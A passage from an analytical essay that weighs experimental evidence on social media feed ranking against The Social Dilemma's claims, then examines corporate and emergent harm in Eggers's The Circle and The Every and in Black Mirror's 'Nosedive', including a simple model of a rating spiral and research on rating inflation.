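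The film's warning about extremism is mainly about video, and the evidence there is weaker than its interviews suggest. Gauthier and colleagues report that earlier studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see increasingly one-sided material. Auditors of YouTube often use automated accounts, which watch a chosen set of videos and record what the site recommends next. Because these accounts have no tastes of their own, they can separate the effect of YouTube's software from the viewer's choices, but they can't show whether a person would click on a recommended video or believe it.

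The story of Caleb, a real young man and the subject of the *New York Times* podcast *Rabbit Hole*, is a lot like Ben's. YouTube recommended a video to him, he watched many more by the same person, and he ended up on the far right. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger asks how different the recommendations would have had to be to prevent this. The man in the video was already popular, so Caleb might well have found him anyway. Munger argues that between about 2013 and 2017, YouTube had many far-right political videos in a style that appealed to people like Caleb and almost no left-wing equivalent. Any system that noticed his interest in politics would have offered him much the same thing. Caleb later left the far right after watching left-wing creators on the same site.

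One case isn't enough to establish how much the software contributed, and Munger grants that it matches viewers to videos efficiently and speeds up some trends. But his question is also worth asking about Ben's story, because the control room explains why the Extreme Center videos reach Ben but not why they appeal to him.

### Political views

Political scientists distinguish people's views on issues from hostility between supporters of rival parties, which they call affective polarization. They often measure this hostility with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

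In one of the 2020 Meta experiments, Guess and colleagues found that users given chronological feeds for three months did not differ significantly from the control group in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The study was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. In another of the experiments, researchers cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

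These results deserve some weight, but the break-glass measures may have made the ranked feed unusually mild for part of the study, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups. Meta also helped shape the research. Iyer reports that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

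More importantly, taking a ranked feed away from people who have used one for years is a poor test of what happened when they first got it. Gauthier and colleagues could test both adding and removing the ranked feed on X, because 24% of their participants were using the chronological feed when the study began. The table shows that group's results after seven weeks.

| View or behaviour | Stayed on chronological feed | Moved to ranked feed |
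|---|---|---|
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The ranked feed moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political opinions. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to be sure. Switching the ranked feed off did not produce a comparable shift in the liberal direction.

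The team's explanation is that people follow accounts they discover through the ranked feed and keep following them afterwards. When the team checked participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study, those of people who had been moved to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Turning the ranking off at that point would therefore not remove all of its influence.

This would explain why the Meta experiments found nothing, but the explanation is uncertain. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they like control. The result also comes from one platform in one summer, under an owner with strong political views. It does show that a ranked feed can shift opinions on current events within weeks, but partisanship and affective polarization did not change, and nobody in the experiment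 is known to have changed as completely as Ben does.

Affective polarization did change when researchers altered the content more directly. Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them. After a week, those participants rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did. A separate group saw 23% more hostile posts and rated the other party's supporters 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to three or more years of the long-term trend in American polarization. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Northeastern University reports the same effect, about two degrees in either direction, for the version published in *Science* in 2025.

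Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect over a much longer period. Their rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations on average and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Of the two most effective rankings, one promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added posts from reliable news outlets. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, so the result could be due to chance. All five rankings had effects in the same direction, but this is only partly reassuring because the researchers compared them all with the same control group.

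The average effect in this study is also slightly smaller than the 2020 Facebook experiment could detect, so opposite headlines about whether feeds polarize people can be based on nearly identical numbers.

The findings of Piccardi and colleagues, who changed how people felt about the other party, are compatible with those of Gauthier and colleagues, who did not. The first team moved one kind of post up or down the feed, while the second compared two feeds that both contained plenty of politics. Hostile posts can make people more hostile even if X's ranking is no worse in this respect than a chronological feed.

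### Wellbeing

None of the experiments that measured lasting wellbeing found an effect. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction after seven weeks, and Stray and colleagues tracked mental health, among other outcomes, over six months.

Feeds do affect people's moods while they are using them. Piccardi and colleagues found that participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their sadness almost 4 points lower, in surveys that appeared between posts. Seeing more hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. When the researchers later asked about the whole week, the differences were no longer significant.

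A feed that is better for politics can also be less pleasant. The rankings in Stray and colleagues' experiment made people's reported experiences of social media slightly worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two rankings, one that added news and one that showed people posts challenging their stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. People may dislike reading things that upset their expectations, or they may have missed the posts the new ones replaced.

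These results reveal little about Ben and his sister Isla, the film's main concern, because three of the four teams recruited only adults and the participants in the fourth, Gauthier's, were about 50 on average. The experiments also compared one feed with another, so they can't show whether people would be happier without social media. Another user could criticise Isla's looks just as easily on a chronological feed. The film's figures on self-harm and suicide among American girls describe a serious problem, but a national trend can't show how much of that problem was caused by feeds, because many other things changed in girls' lives over the same years.

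### Effects on a whole society

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss part of what a feed might do. Suppose that a woman's hostility towards the other party depends partly on her own feed and partly on everyone else's:

hostility = a × (1 if her own feed is ranked, 0 if not) + b × (share of all users with ranked feeds) + other causes

An experimenter who switches a few thousand people to a chronological feed changes the first term for them but barely changes the second, because millions of other users keep their ranked feeds. The difference in hostility between the two groups is therefore a. If the platform switched everyone, hostility would change by a + b, but neither this experiment nor a company's A/B tests can estimate b.

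There are good reasons to think b is not zero. Users in the 2020 experiment who had chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. According to research that Stray and colleagues cite, people who become less polarized also like and share posts that are less polarizing, so a change to one person's feed can reach others. The largest effect may come through politicians, journalists and other people who post for a living. They adapt to whatever the ranking rewards, and a few thousand altered feeds give them no reason to change. For these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect that a platform adopting one of their rankings for everyone would reduce polarization by more than they measured.

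That is a reasonable prediction, but the experiments can't measure b, so they don't show that it is large. They are equally compatible with a small b, or even one that works in the opposite direction, if people who see hostile posts everywhere learn to ignore them. Anyone who claims that feeds have transformed a whole society needs separate evidence.

Some separate evidence suggests that feeds are not the main cause of polarization. American affective polarization has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the rise began long before ranked social media. Between 1996 and 2012, it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Feeds could still have made it worse in later years. To find out, researchers would need a platform to change the feed for entire communities, so that friends and local politicians were affected together, and leave it unchanged for similar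 communities.

### How the four claims hold up

| Claim | Verdict for US adults | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds increase time spent | Supported | Chronological feeds reduced use of Facebook and Instagram, and the ranked feed increased engagement on X |
| Feeds steer users to extreme content | Contested | Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts, but research on YouTube found little sign of filter bubbles |
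| Feeds change users' politics | Contested | Opinions shifted on X in 2023 but not on Facebook or Instagram in 2020; a conversion like Ben's is unsupported |
| Feeds harm wellbeing | Unsupported as a lasting effect | Ranking changed momentary anger and sadness, with no lasting effect on wellbeing; the experiments leave the question open for teenagers |

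## The company as villain in The Circle and The Every

In *The Social Dilemma*, the software has intentions, and no executive enters the control room. In Dave Eggers's satirical novel *The Circle* (2013) and its sequel, *The Every* (2021), by contrast, the software has no wishes, but the people who run the company behind it have names, speeches and ambitions. The company is a corporate villain, meaning that its aims and those of its leaders explain the harm.

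In one respect a company head is a fairer target than a talking algorithm, because people at real companies choose what a feed should increase. Sometimes they know the harm their choice will do, as Facebook did when it deployed the weaker "bad for the world" model. Unlike a villain's actions, though, many of a feed's effects are unintended. One way to test how much a story depends on its villain is to ask whether the harm would remain if decent people ran the company. In Eggers's novels, the answer depends on who proposes each step and who goes along with it.

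### Mae Holland's job

The Circle is a Californian company that has absorbed Google, Facebook and Twitter. It grew out of TruYou, a system that replaced a person's many accounts and passwords with one verified identity. Mae Holland, a graduate in her twenties, leaves a dull job at a utility when her college friend Annie, a senior figure at the Circle, gets her hired. The company's health plan later covers her father, who has multiple sclerosis.

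Mae starts in Customer Experience, where she answers customers' questions and they score her answers. Refinery29 (2017) compares her pleas for a perfect score to an Uber driver's hope for five stars. Her desk fills with screens as the company adds duties, and *Digital Individual Freedoms in Danger in Eggers’s Dystopias* (Mastroianni Greco, 2024) puts the final count at seven. She also has to keep up with colleagues' messages, party invitations, and a stream of "zings" (short public posts) and "smiles" (likes).

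Her Participation Rank, or PartiRank, ranks her against her colleagues by how active she is in all this. In an excerpt that Longform reproduces, Mae decides at six one evening to improve it. She sends 4 zings, 32 comments and 88 smiles in an hour, about two a minute, and reaches 7,288th place. By eight she has joined 11 discussion groups, sent 12 more zings and signed up for 67 more feeds, which gains her another 416 places. Almost 6,900 colleagues are still ahead of her, and she turns to the few hundred posts she has missed on another feed.

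PartiRank is a proxy objective, because the company wants employees who feel part of a community but counts their comments and smiles. Mae stays late to raise her rank, without her bosses having to order it. Because PartiRank is a ranking, she can rise only if someone else falls, and if everyone worked as hard as she does that evening, nobody's rank would change.

Mae enjoys much of this, but it also frightens her. *Demoxie*, Maurer and Rostboll's article on the novel's picture of online democracy, describes both her delight in each new device and her anxiety attacks. A few times a week she senses a black tear opening inside her and hears "the screams of millions of invisible souls" through it. A company that measured only her activity would conclude that she was thriving. Researchers found something similar on Twitter, where the posts that engaged people were often not the ones they preferred.

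A recommender system plays little part in Mae's troubles, though. The volume of her feeds wears her down, and the plot depends on cameras instead of software that picks posts. The cameras, called SeeChange, are small and cheap enough to put anywhere, and anyone can watch the video. After an argument with her ex-boyfriend Mercer, Mae takes a boat from a closed rental centre for a midnight paddle. SeeChange cameras on the waterfront record her, and the police arrest her.

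Mae expects the company to fire her, but Eamon Bailey, one of its three leaders, questions her until she condemns her own behaviour and produces the slogans "Secrets are lies", "Sharing is caring" and "Privacy is theft". The last slogan partly means that anyone who goes kayaking alone and keeps it to herself is stealing the experience from people who cannot go, such as Bailey's son Gunner, who has cerebral palsy.

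As penance, Mae "goes transparent" by wearing a camera from morning until night while millions of people watch. Her only breaks are in the bathroom, which is now the only place she and Annie can talk frankly.

Mercer has moved away to escape the Circle. Mae demonstrates SoulSearch on stage, a program that enlists the company's users to find missing people. After it locates a fugitive criminal, she picks Mercer as the next target. Drones chase him until he drives off a bridge. According to an essay from CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge University, Bailey later says the crash would never have happened if everyone had self-driving cars.

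### Three leaders and an eager employee

The Circle's leaders, known as the Three Wise Men, contribute to the harm in different ways.

- Ty Gospodinov, who wears a hoodie and seldom appears in person, invented TruYou because he wanted the internet to be simpler and more open. He brought in the other two when the company went public, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Circle by Dave Eggers*.
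- Tom Stenton, the chief executive, turned the invention into a profitable monopoly. He enjoys money and influence, and he fights the company's enemies.
- Bailey is its public face and its preacher. He wants everyone's life to be visible except his own. Annie says that everybody loves him and that she thinks he loves them back.

Stenton is the only one of the three who resembles an ordinary villain. Eggers shows this with an aquarium in which Stenton puts a shark, an octopus and a seahorse together. According to LitCharts' study guide to *The Circle*, the animals stand for Stenton, Bailey and Ty, who were supposed to balance one another. The shark eats everything else in the tank. On this reading, greed is to blame because it has consumed Bailey's ideals and Ty's invention, though CRASSH's essayist found the metaphor clunky.

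Stenton is harder to blame for the rest of the plot, because so much of it depends on Mae. The novelist Margaret Atwood, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, wrote that Mae's main terror is being cast out of the Circle. Mae measures her worth in messages, smiles and viewers. Bailey encourages her, but nobody threatens her into spending her evening climbing the ranking, adopting his slogans, or choosing Mercer in front of a crowd that wants a second success.

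Mae stays partly for approval and partly because her father's treatment depends on the company's insurance, but Eggers doesn't present her as trapped. When she asks Mercer whether he imagines people like her sitting in a room and plotting world domination, he says no. "Individually you don't know what you're doing collectively," he tells her. His answer is close to a definition of diffuse optimization, although the novel also has a predatory chief executive.

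### Two endings

Late in the novel, Mae discovers that Kalden, a mysterious colleague she has had an affair with, is Ty. He wants to stop the Circle before "completion", when everyone will have to use it for public life, including voting. He warns her that giving everybody a voice in this way produces "mob rule", and asks for her help because he can't stop the company alone. Mae pretends to agree, then betrays him to the other leaders.

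Months later Mae is sure she has prevented an "apocalypse", according to LitCharts. Annie has collapsed from stress or exhaustion and lies in a coma. Looking at Annie, Mae wonders when the Circle will be able to read people's thoughts.

James Ponsoldt's 2017 film, which he wrote with Eggers, ends with Mae (Emma Watson) turning on her bosses, Bailey (Tom Hanks) and Stenton (Patton Oswalt). She calls them to the stage and invites them to go transparent too. Ty has found their private email accounts, and Mae has already made the contents public.

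This takes away two powerful men's privacy without giving anyone else more. Refinery29 called it a victory for privacy, but Mae goes on arguing for transparency after someone cuts the power and the audience lights the stage with phones. In the last scene she is kayaking again, untroubled by the drones that follow her.

In the novel, Ty offers Mae, an ordinary employee, a way out, and she refuses it because she believes in the company. The fault extends to people like her. In the film it lies mainly with two hypocrites who exempted themselves from their own rules, and the solution is to apply the rules to them too.

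Ponsoldt also changed earlier scenes to prepare for his ending. In the film, Mae's kayak capsizes and the cameras save her life, so she has a good reason to trust them. When an audience member calls for Mercer, Mae hesitates until Bailey talks her into it. Bustle (2017) noted that Bailey has a larger part and is more of a villain than in the novel. These changes make Mae much easier to forgive, though she is still the one who suggests that every voter should need a Circle account.

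The Jesuit Post's *Emma Watson, ‘The Circle,’ and Satire Gone Awry* (2017) argued that the new climax lost the satire of our own consumption of technology. In Business Insider's *The director of 'The Circle' explains why the movie makes huge changes*, Ponsoldt defended the ending's "ambiguity", saying that viewers hope youth and idealism will improve things, but it doesn't always work that way. James Berardinelli wrote on his site ReelViews that he could not tell whether the film was for or against technology. The drones in the last scene support Ponsoldt's reading, but an audience that has just watched two guilty men squirm on stage could easily miss it.

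### Delaney Wells and the intolerable apps

By the time of *The Every*, the Circle has bought an online retailer that everyone calls "the jungle", a thinly disguised Amazon, and changed its name to the Every. Mae is its chief executive. Delaney Wells, a former forest ranger, takes a job there to destroy it.

She plans to propose products so invasive that the public will turn against the company. She gets through her interview by pitching an app that detects whether the person you are talking to is lying. Her housemate, Wes Makazian, builds the prototype. She then moves from team to team, giving each a worse idea. One app tells users whether their friends are truthful and loyal, and another tells them whether they enjoyed the meal they just ate. A third rates their orgasms and compares them with the neighbours'.

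Delaney expects the apps to cause outrage, but people love them all because they offer a certainty people crave. Eggers told Segal, in *Dave Eggers on Writing About the Absurdities of Mass Surveillance*, that the book began with the question of whether any idea could be bad enough to make users say "enough", and that the answer was "of course, no". He thinks people increasingly trust a machine's number over a person's judgement because it looks fairer. One of his jokes is about art students who refuse to let their professors grade them and ask for an algorithm.

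The plan also fails because Delaney tries to discredit the company by thinking of new things to measure, which is what its keenest employees do. The Every can sell her ideas without knowing her motives, and if the public likes the products, her work helps the company.

Delaney also loses her allies. The Every hires Wes, who does so well there that he gives up on the sabotage. Meena Agarwal, Delaney's old professor and a fierce opponent of monopolies, sends her increasingly distressed letters about working for the company and then joins it herself. Mastroianni Greco attributes Agarwal's move to an innovative cancer treatment that the company can offer. Gabriel Chu, a colleague who claims to belong to a secret resistance, is working for Mae.

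On a hike with Mae, Delaney makes her most radical proposal, a single public score for a person's total value, similar to the rating system in "Nosedive". Mae then pushes her off a cliff. Although Mae champions transparency, she needs privacy to commit the murder, so she has switched off all tracking for the day and put on weighted men's boots to mislead any investigators. At the end of the book, she is preparing to present a radical new app.

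Before that scene, Eggers moves most of the blame from the company to its customers. The employees who come after Mae no longer need to persuade anyone, and even sabotage becomes a popular product. *The New York Times* headlined Chelsea Leu's review with the claim that in the novel "the Problem With Big Tech Is Us".

Blaming users this way has two problems. First, Eggers decided that they would accept everything, so their enthusiasm isn't evidence about real people. Facebook's users, by contrast, were commenting and sharing less in 2017, and companies run A/B tests partly because some changes drive people away. Second, Agarwal accepts the company to get medical treatment, much as Mae's family once depended on its insurance. Giving in to a monopoly that controls her health care is different from welcoming its products, as the orgasm app's users do.

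### Replacing the leaders

If kind and honest people took over each company but kept its products, customers and monopoly, some of the harm would disappear at once. The rest would remain, because the leaders' characters don't cause it.

| Harm | Who brings it about | With decent leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Mae's exhaustion and dread | The rankings, and her wish to do well in them | Remains until someone abolishes the rankings |
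| Politicians lose their privacy | The Circle strong-arms them into going transparent | Largely disappears |
| Mercer's death | Mae chooses him, and users hunt him down | Could still happen |
| Intrusive apps in *The Every* | Delaney and Wes invent them, the company sells them, and users adopt them | Remains unless the leaders refuse to sell them |
| Delaney's death | Mae | Disappears |

In *The Circle*, a more decent Bailey would still do much of the same harm, because his main fault is his mistaken belief that everyone would be better off if nothing were private. He may well love people, as Annie thinks. A more honest man with the same belief would wear a camera himself, but he would still ask Mae to wear one. Atwood made a similar point when she classed the novel as Menippean satire, which treats moral failings as "intellectual perversions" more than flaws of character. She thought Eggers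 wanted to show that good intentions can lead people astray more blindly than bad ones.

Ty's story is evidence for both sides. He meant well when he invented TruYou, and it still became the basis of the monopoly, which suggests that well-meaning leaders are not enough. But the monopoly also depended on Stenton, whom Ty had brought in to run the business. Three leaders with Ty's later doubts could have halted completion, just as the other animals in the aquarium would probably have survived without the shark. So decent leaders would probably have stopped the Circle from taking over elections, but only if they had recognised the danger, and they would not have stopped Mae from staring at her ranking at eight in the evening.

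Eggers's sequel only partly tests whether a better-intentioned leader would make the company less harmful. Mae, who once just wanted to do well, has replaced the three men and the company is worse than before, but by then she is a murderer. Delaney is a better test, because she and Wes are decent people who want the company to fail, and their ideas still make it stronger. If good intentions can't prevent the harm even when the people inventing the products have them, a better-intentioned leader might not achieve much either.

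User demand explains why an app that spies on friendships succeeds, but not why the Every sells it, since someone at the company still has to approve it. The Every has no serious rival, so if its chief executive refused to release such an app, users could not get one elsewhere. A decent and determined chief executive could therefore prevent more harm there than at a company with competitors, which might lose its users to a less scrupulous firm.

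Even then, one company would control most of what people buy and know. Eggers told Segal that a "benevolent monopoly" might well get global warming under control, but that it would make everyone subjects of "an autocratic tech fiefdom". Discussing the first book in GBH's *In The Circle, What We Give Up When We Share Ourselves* (2017), he said he had never met "some villainous person" at these companies, although he sometimes heard their employees say things that sounded "really, really wrong". He then worried about what would happen if a "sinister, black-hearted person" got hold of all that data. The two concerns are compatible, because well-meaning people can build a monopoly whose danger depends partly on who inherits it.

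### What Eggers did not research

Before writing *The Circle*, Eggers deliberately did not visit Google, Facebook, Twitter or any other internet campus, interview their employees or read books about the companies he was satirising. He told McSweeney's, in *A Brief Q&A with Dave Eggers About The Circle*, that he didn't want any one company or real person to influence him and that the book was less about technology than about "its implications for our sense of humanity and balance". He founded McSweeney's, so the interview was not a hostile one. For *The Every* he read some books on the ethics of technology, including one by Cathy O'Neil, who appears in *The Social Dilemma*, but none about how the companies work.

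Some reviewers thought *The Circle* showed Eggers's ignorance of his subject. Alexis Madrigal of *The Atlantic*, quoted in Boing Boing (2013), had never met anyone as "dumb and unthinking about social media" as nearly all the characters. He thought the clearest sign of ignorance was that Eggers had put livestreaming at the centre of the company's business when almost nobody watched livestreams. *Genre in the Mainstream* (2013), a column on the science-fiction site Tor.com, called the book "a lead balloon" as a novel of the tech industry and complained that it kept slipping into nostalgia. Salon's *Dave Eggers to the Internet* (2013) called it "a fundamentally conservative tract".

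Madrigal's example has aged badly. Refinery29 pointed out in 2017 that Facebook Live had arrived after the novel and that broadcasting oneself had become routine. The complaint that the novel's people behave implausibly is stronger. Fortune's *Fictional fears of an all-powerful tech giant* (2013) found it hard to believe that the whole world would embrace transparency so quickly and watch Mae at work. The CRASSH essay questioned whether her viewers had jobs and why any politician would agree to wear a camera. An implausible public weakens the novel more than a mistake about technology would, because Eggers can blame the public only if his public is believable. The essay found his account of life inside the company, with its insincere talk and pressure to conform, much more convincing.

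Admirers thought critics who made such complaints wanted the wrong kind of book. Atwood warned readers not to expect rounded characters and called *The Circle* a challenging entertainment whose arguments they would have to think through for themselves. DURA (2014), a review site at the University of Dundee, argued that schemes such as putting tracking chips in children are so obviously imaginary that they let people examine their fears, but conceded that the book might seem patronising or didactic. Maurer and Rostboll found the novel rather simplistic in design but convincing about what technology feels like. Mic's *Dave Eggers' 'The Circle' is a Status Update for All Social Media* praised Eggers for showing people who join in "without much prompting" instead of another Big Brother.

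The defence works for the tracking chips, because people can decide whether they want one in their child without knowing how it works. It works less well for Eggers's picture of how a company goes wrong. He told McSweeney's, in *A Short Interview with Dave Eggers About the New Film The Circle*, that the story was about "abuse of power", and for that he needed Stenton. Research might have given him a better character for his other theme, the damage that people do with good intentions. The year before the novel came out, YouTube switched from clicks to watch time. A manager who made that decision to get rid of clickbait, and then had to live with what watch time encouraged, would have been more unsettling than the shark.

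## Harm without a villain in "Nosedive"

"Nosedive", which opened the third series of *Black Mirror* on Netflix in October 2016, has no equivalent of Stenton or the three men at the control panel. Its characters rate each other from one to five stars after every conversation and post. Eye implants let them see anyone's average, which affects that person's housing and medical treatment. Lacie Pound, an office worker played by Bryce Dallas Howard, begins the episode with a score of 4.2 and ends it in a cell with a score below 1, although nobody set out to ruin her.

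Lacie's fall is largely emergent harm, a bad result that many people cause without intending it, by each responding sensibly to a rule. TV Tropes' *Black Mirror*, a fan-written guide, describes a smaller case at her office. Her colleague Chester has left his partner, most of their friends have taken the partner's side, and his score has dropped to 3.1. Lacie feels sorry for him until a co-worker tells her that everyone is against him, and then she sides with them. Later she ignores him when he begs for stars, because a consultant has told her that contact with low-rated people is holding her back. Chester falls to 2.4 and can no longer get into the building. His colleagues together shut him out of his job by being loyal to a friend or protecting their own scores.

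Chester suffers because his employer and everyone he meets act on his rating. There is no hidden planner whose exposure would end this. YouTube could deal with misleading thumbnails by no longer ranking videos by clicks, but a better metric wouldn't help Chester much, because his ratings already measure roughly what they are supposed to, which is how people feel about him.

Emergent harm is closely related to diffuse optimization, but people make nearly all of the small choices in "Nosedive", while software makes many of those behind a feed. No employer runs the episode's ratings, whereas the Circle runs PartiRank.

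### Lacie's fall, step by step

Lacie and her brother Ryan have four weeks to leave their flat. She wants to move to Pelican Cove. The rent shocks her, but tenants who score above 4.5 get 20% off, according to Nerdist's *BLACK MIRROR Recap*. A consultant at the firm Reputelligent estimates that she will need 18 months to reach that score. Many of her five-star ratings come from service workers who expect five stars in return. To raise her score faster, she needs approval from people in the "high fours", and the consultant warns her that they notice when someone is trying too hard. The episode implies that their ratings count for more than other people's, though nobody says so.

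Lacie then posts a photo of Mr. Rags, a doll she made as a child with her friend Naomi, who is now rated 4.8. Naomi gives the photo five stars, calls Lacie, and asks her to be maid of honour at a wedding full of highly rated guests. Lacie pays a non-refundable deposit on the flat and rehearses her speech, including the tear she plans to shed.

The first three scores below come from Reactor's *Trying Too Hard* (2016), a review of the episode, and the last from TV Tropes.

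| Stage | Lacie's score | Who marks her down |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving home | 4.183 | Ryan, after she gives him one star in a quarrel; two taxi drivers; a 4.8 on whom she spills a drink |
| Airport | 3.1 | People behind her in the queue; a guard, who takes off a whole point |
| On the road | 2.6 | A charging-station attendant; passing drivers |
| Wedding | Below 1 | The guests |

At the airport, the airline cancels Lacie's flight and will book only passengers rated 4.2 or higher on the next one. She misses the cut-off by 0.017. When she swears at the airline's agent, the agent calls a guard, who takes a full point off Lacie's score for 24 hours and puts her on "double damage", under which low ratings count twice.

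If four people give Lacie five stars and a fifth gives her one, the ratings average 4.2. If the one-star rating counts twice, the average falls to 3.67. TV Obsessive describes the penalty as doubling every rating, good or bad, which would also let Lacie recover faster if people were kind to her, but few are.

The only car she can rent is an old electric model, and the charging station has no adapter for it. She gives the attendant five stars and he gives her two, because it "wasn't a meaningful encounter". When she tries to hitch a lift, some drivers give her one star just for having a low score. Susan, a truck driver with a score of 1.4, picks her up. Susan used to have a 4.6, but she stopped caring about her score after her husband, whose score was 4.3, lost a place in a cancer treatment programme to someone with a 4.4.

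Naomi calls and tells Lacie not to come. Before inviting her, Naomi had run simulations, which predicted that having an old friend with a 4.2 beside her would raise Naomi's own score by at least 0.2, but a friend below 3 is no use to her. Lacie goes anyway, arrives muddy and drunk, gives a furious version of her speech and threatens the doll with a knife. The guests mark her down and security guards drag her away. In the last scene, with her implants gone, she and a man in the opposite cell shout insults at each other and enjoy it, because neither can rate the other.

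### The people who made the rules

No company, owner or programmer drives the plot. Most of the people who hurt Lacie have small, understandable reasons. A taxi driver is annoyed because she takes too long to get in, and by the logic of the ratings, Naomi is right to keep her away.

Some of the harm comes from deliberate decisions, though. Somebody at the airline chose the 4.2 cut-off, somebody wrote the rule on double damage, and the guard deliberately applies that rule. His deduction accounts for one of the slightly more than three points Lacie loses, and the doubling makes her later losses worse. Someone must also have decided that a score should affect who gets cancer treatment. The episode leaves out the people who made these rules, much as the control room in *The Social Dilemma* omits the designers who kept the photo out of the email. A viewer could easily conclude that nobody could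 help Lacie, when the airline could have sold her a ticket.

The rating system is also still in place when the story ends. SlashFilm's *Black Mirror's Funniest Episode Was Written By Two Sitcom Legends* prefers an earlier episode of the sitcom *Community* with a similar premise, in which two characters tear the system down. Nobody in "Nosedive" tries to, and Lacie escapes it only by going to prison.

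### A model of the spiral

A small calculation shows how a slight drop can become permanent even if Lacie's behaviour never changes. It rests on these assumptions, of which only the two thresholds, 4.2 and 4.5, come from the episode:

- High raters, people who score 4.5 or more, give Lacie 4.8 stars on average, and each of their ratings counts three times.
- Everyone else gives her 4.0 stars on average, and their ratings count once.
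- While her score is 4.2 or more, 40% of the people who rate her are high raters. Below 4.2 she can't get onto the flights or into the parties where she would meet them, and the share falls to 5%.

If h is the share of high raters, the average of her new ratings is:

average = (3 × h × 4.8 + (1 − h) × 4.0) / (3 × h + (1 − h))

This gives 4.53 when h is 0.40 and 4.11 when h is 0.05. If each month's new ratings make up 12% of Lacie's score and the old score makes up the rest, she needs 18 months to rise from exactly 4.2 to 4.5, which matches the consultant's estimate.

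| Months | Starting at 4.2 | Starting at 4.183 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.20 | 4.18 |
| 6 | 4.38 | 4.14 |
| 12 | 4.46 | 4.13 |
| 18 | 4.50 | 4.12 |

The gap grows from 0.017 to 0.38 only because she meets different people. High raters treat her the same way in both columns, and so does everyone else.

Lacie could escape this trap if ordinary raters gave her just over 4.1 stars instead of 4.0, which would eventually bring her back above 4.2. But people in the episode also mark her down because her score is already low. If everyone took off 0.2 stars for that reason, her score would settle at 3.91, and ordinary raters would have to raise their ratings by about a third of a star, instead of a tenth, for her to escape.

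The extra weight of highly rated people's votes makes the trap worse but doesn't create it. If every rating counted equally, Lacie would still settle at 4.32 or 4.04, on opposite sides of the cut-off, depending on her starting score. The model depends much more on the assumption that highly rated people give her higher ratings than others do. If both groups gave her 4.3, she would end up at 4.3 whatever her starting score. The episode gives only mixed support for this assumption, since Bethany, an acquaintance who scores at least 4.5, gives Lacie three stars for overdoing the charm.

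### Rating people and ranking posts

A low-ranked post in a feed can get caught in a similar spiral. But the ratings in "Nosedive" are people's judgements of each other, whereas software can rank a post low without anyone thinking badly of its author.

The incentives also differ from those of a feed, where anger can help a post. In "Nosedive", anger lowers a person's score, so Lacie's neighbours are sweet to one another in public. An early draft of the episode was closer to a feed, ending with Lacie's speech (a work presentation in that version) going viral and making her famous.

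The scores that customers give freelancers, drivers and hosts are a better comparison. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large online marketplace where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 by May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%.

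Better work explains only part of the rise in ratings. Employers who called a job "terrible" in their written comments gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. By comparing comments with stars, the researchers estimated that more than half of the increase over six years was inflation, meaning employers gave higher ratings without being more satisfied. The marketplace also asked employers privately whether they would hire the same person again, and 28.4% of those who answered "definitely not" had publicly given four stars or more.

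The researchers think ratings rise because employers don't want to hurt a worker's prospects. Once most ratings are high, a low one does more damage, so employers become more reluctant to give it, and the average rises again. The researchers were able to test this when the marketplace, after collecting private ratings for ten months, began showing each worker's average to future employers, in batches that hid who had given which rating. The private ratings started to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation, because workers could not tell who had given them a low rating.

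Rating inflation is a mild emergent harm. Each employer is being considerate, and together they make the ratings less useful to the next employer. Filippas and colleagues found rising scores in four other marketplaces and cite research showing that nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 got five stars.

By this reasoning, ratings in "Nosedive" should be even more inflated. A low rating there can keep someone from getting a flight or a hospital place, so considerate people should be very reluctant to give one. Raters also risk immediate retaliation, as when Lacie and Ryan give each other one star. Lacie's world should therefore be full of people rated close to 5, and a 4.2 should be embarrassing. The five-star ratings she trades with service workers fit the research, but the one-star ratings strangers give her over a spilled drink do not.

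Rating inflation wouldn't necessarily make Lacie safer. If most passengers scored 4.9, an airline that wanted to favour some of them could raise its cut-off to 4.85, and one bad rating might then strand someone.

### The comparison with China

Reviewers often compare "Nosedive" with China's social credit system. TV Obsessive advises anyone who finds Lacie's trouble at the airport far-fetched to "take a look at China". Chinese courts do keep a blacklist of people who can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. But people get on it by failing to obey a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, rather than by getting low ratings from strangers.

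The system is a loose collection of blacklists, official records on companies and people, and local pilot schemes. Some local governments have given residents points under rules that vary by place, but citizens have no single national score. People often confuse the official system with Sesame Credit, a private scheme that scored its users between 350 and 950 and let some high scorers rent cars without a deposit. A user's score depended partly on the scores of people in their social circle, which would give anyone a reason to avoid a friend like Chester. But the company calculated the scores from its data, and users did not rate each other.

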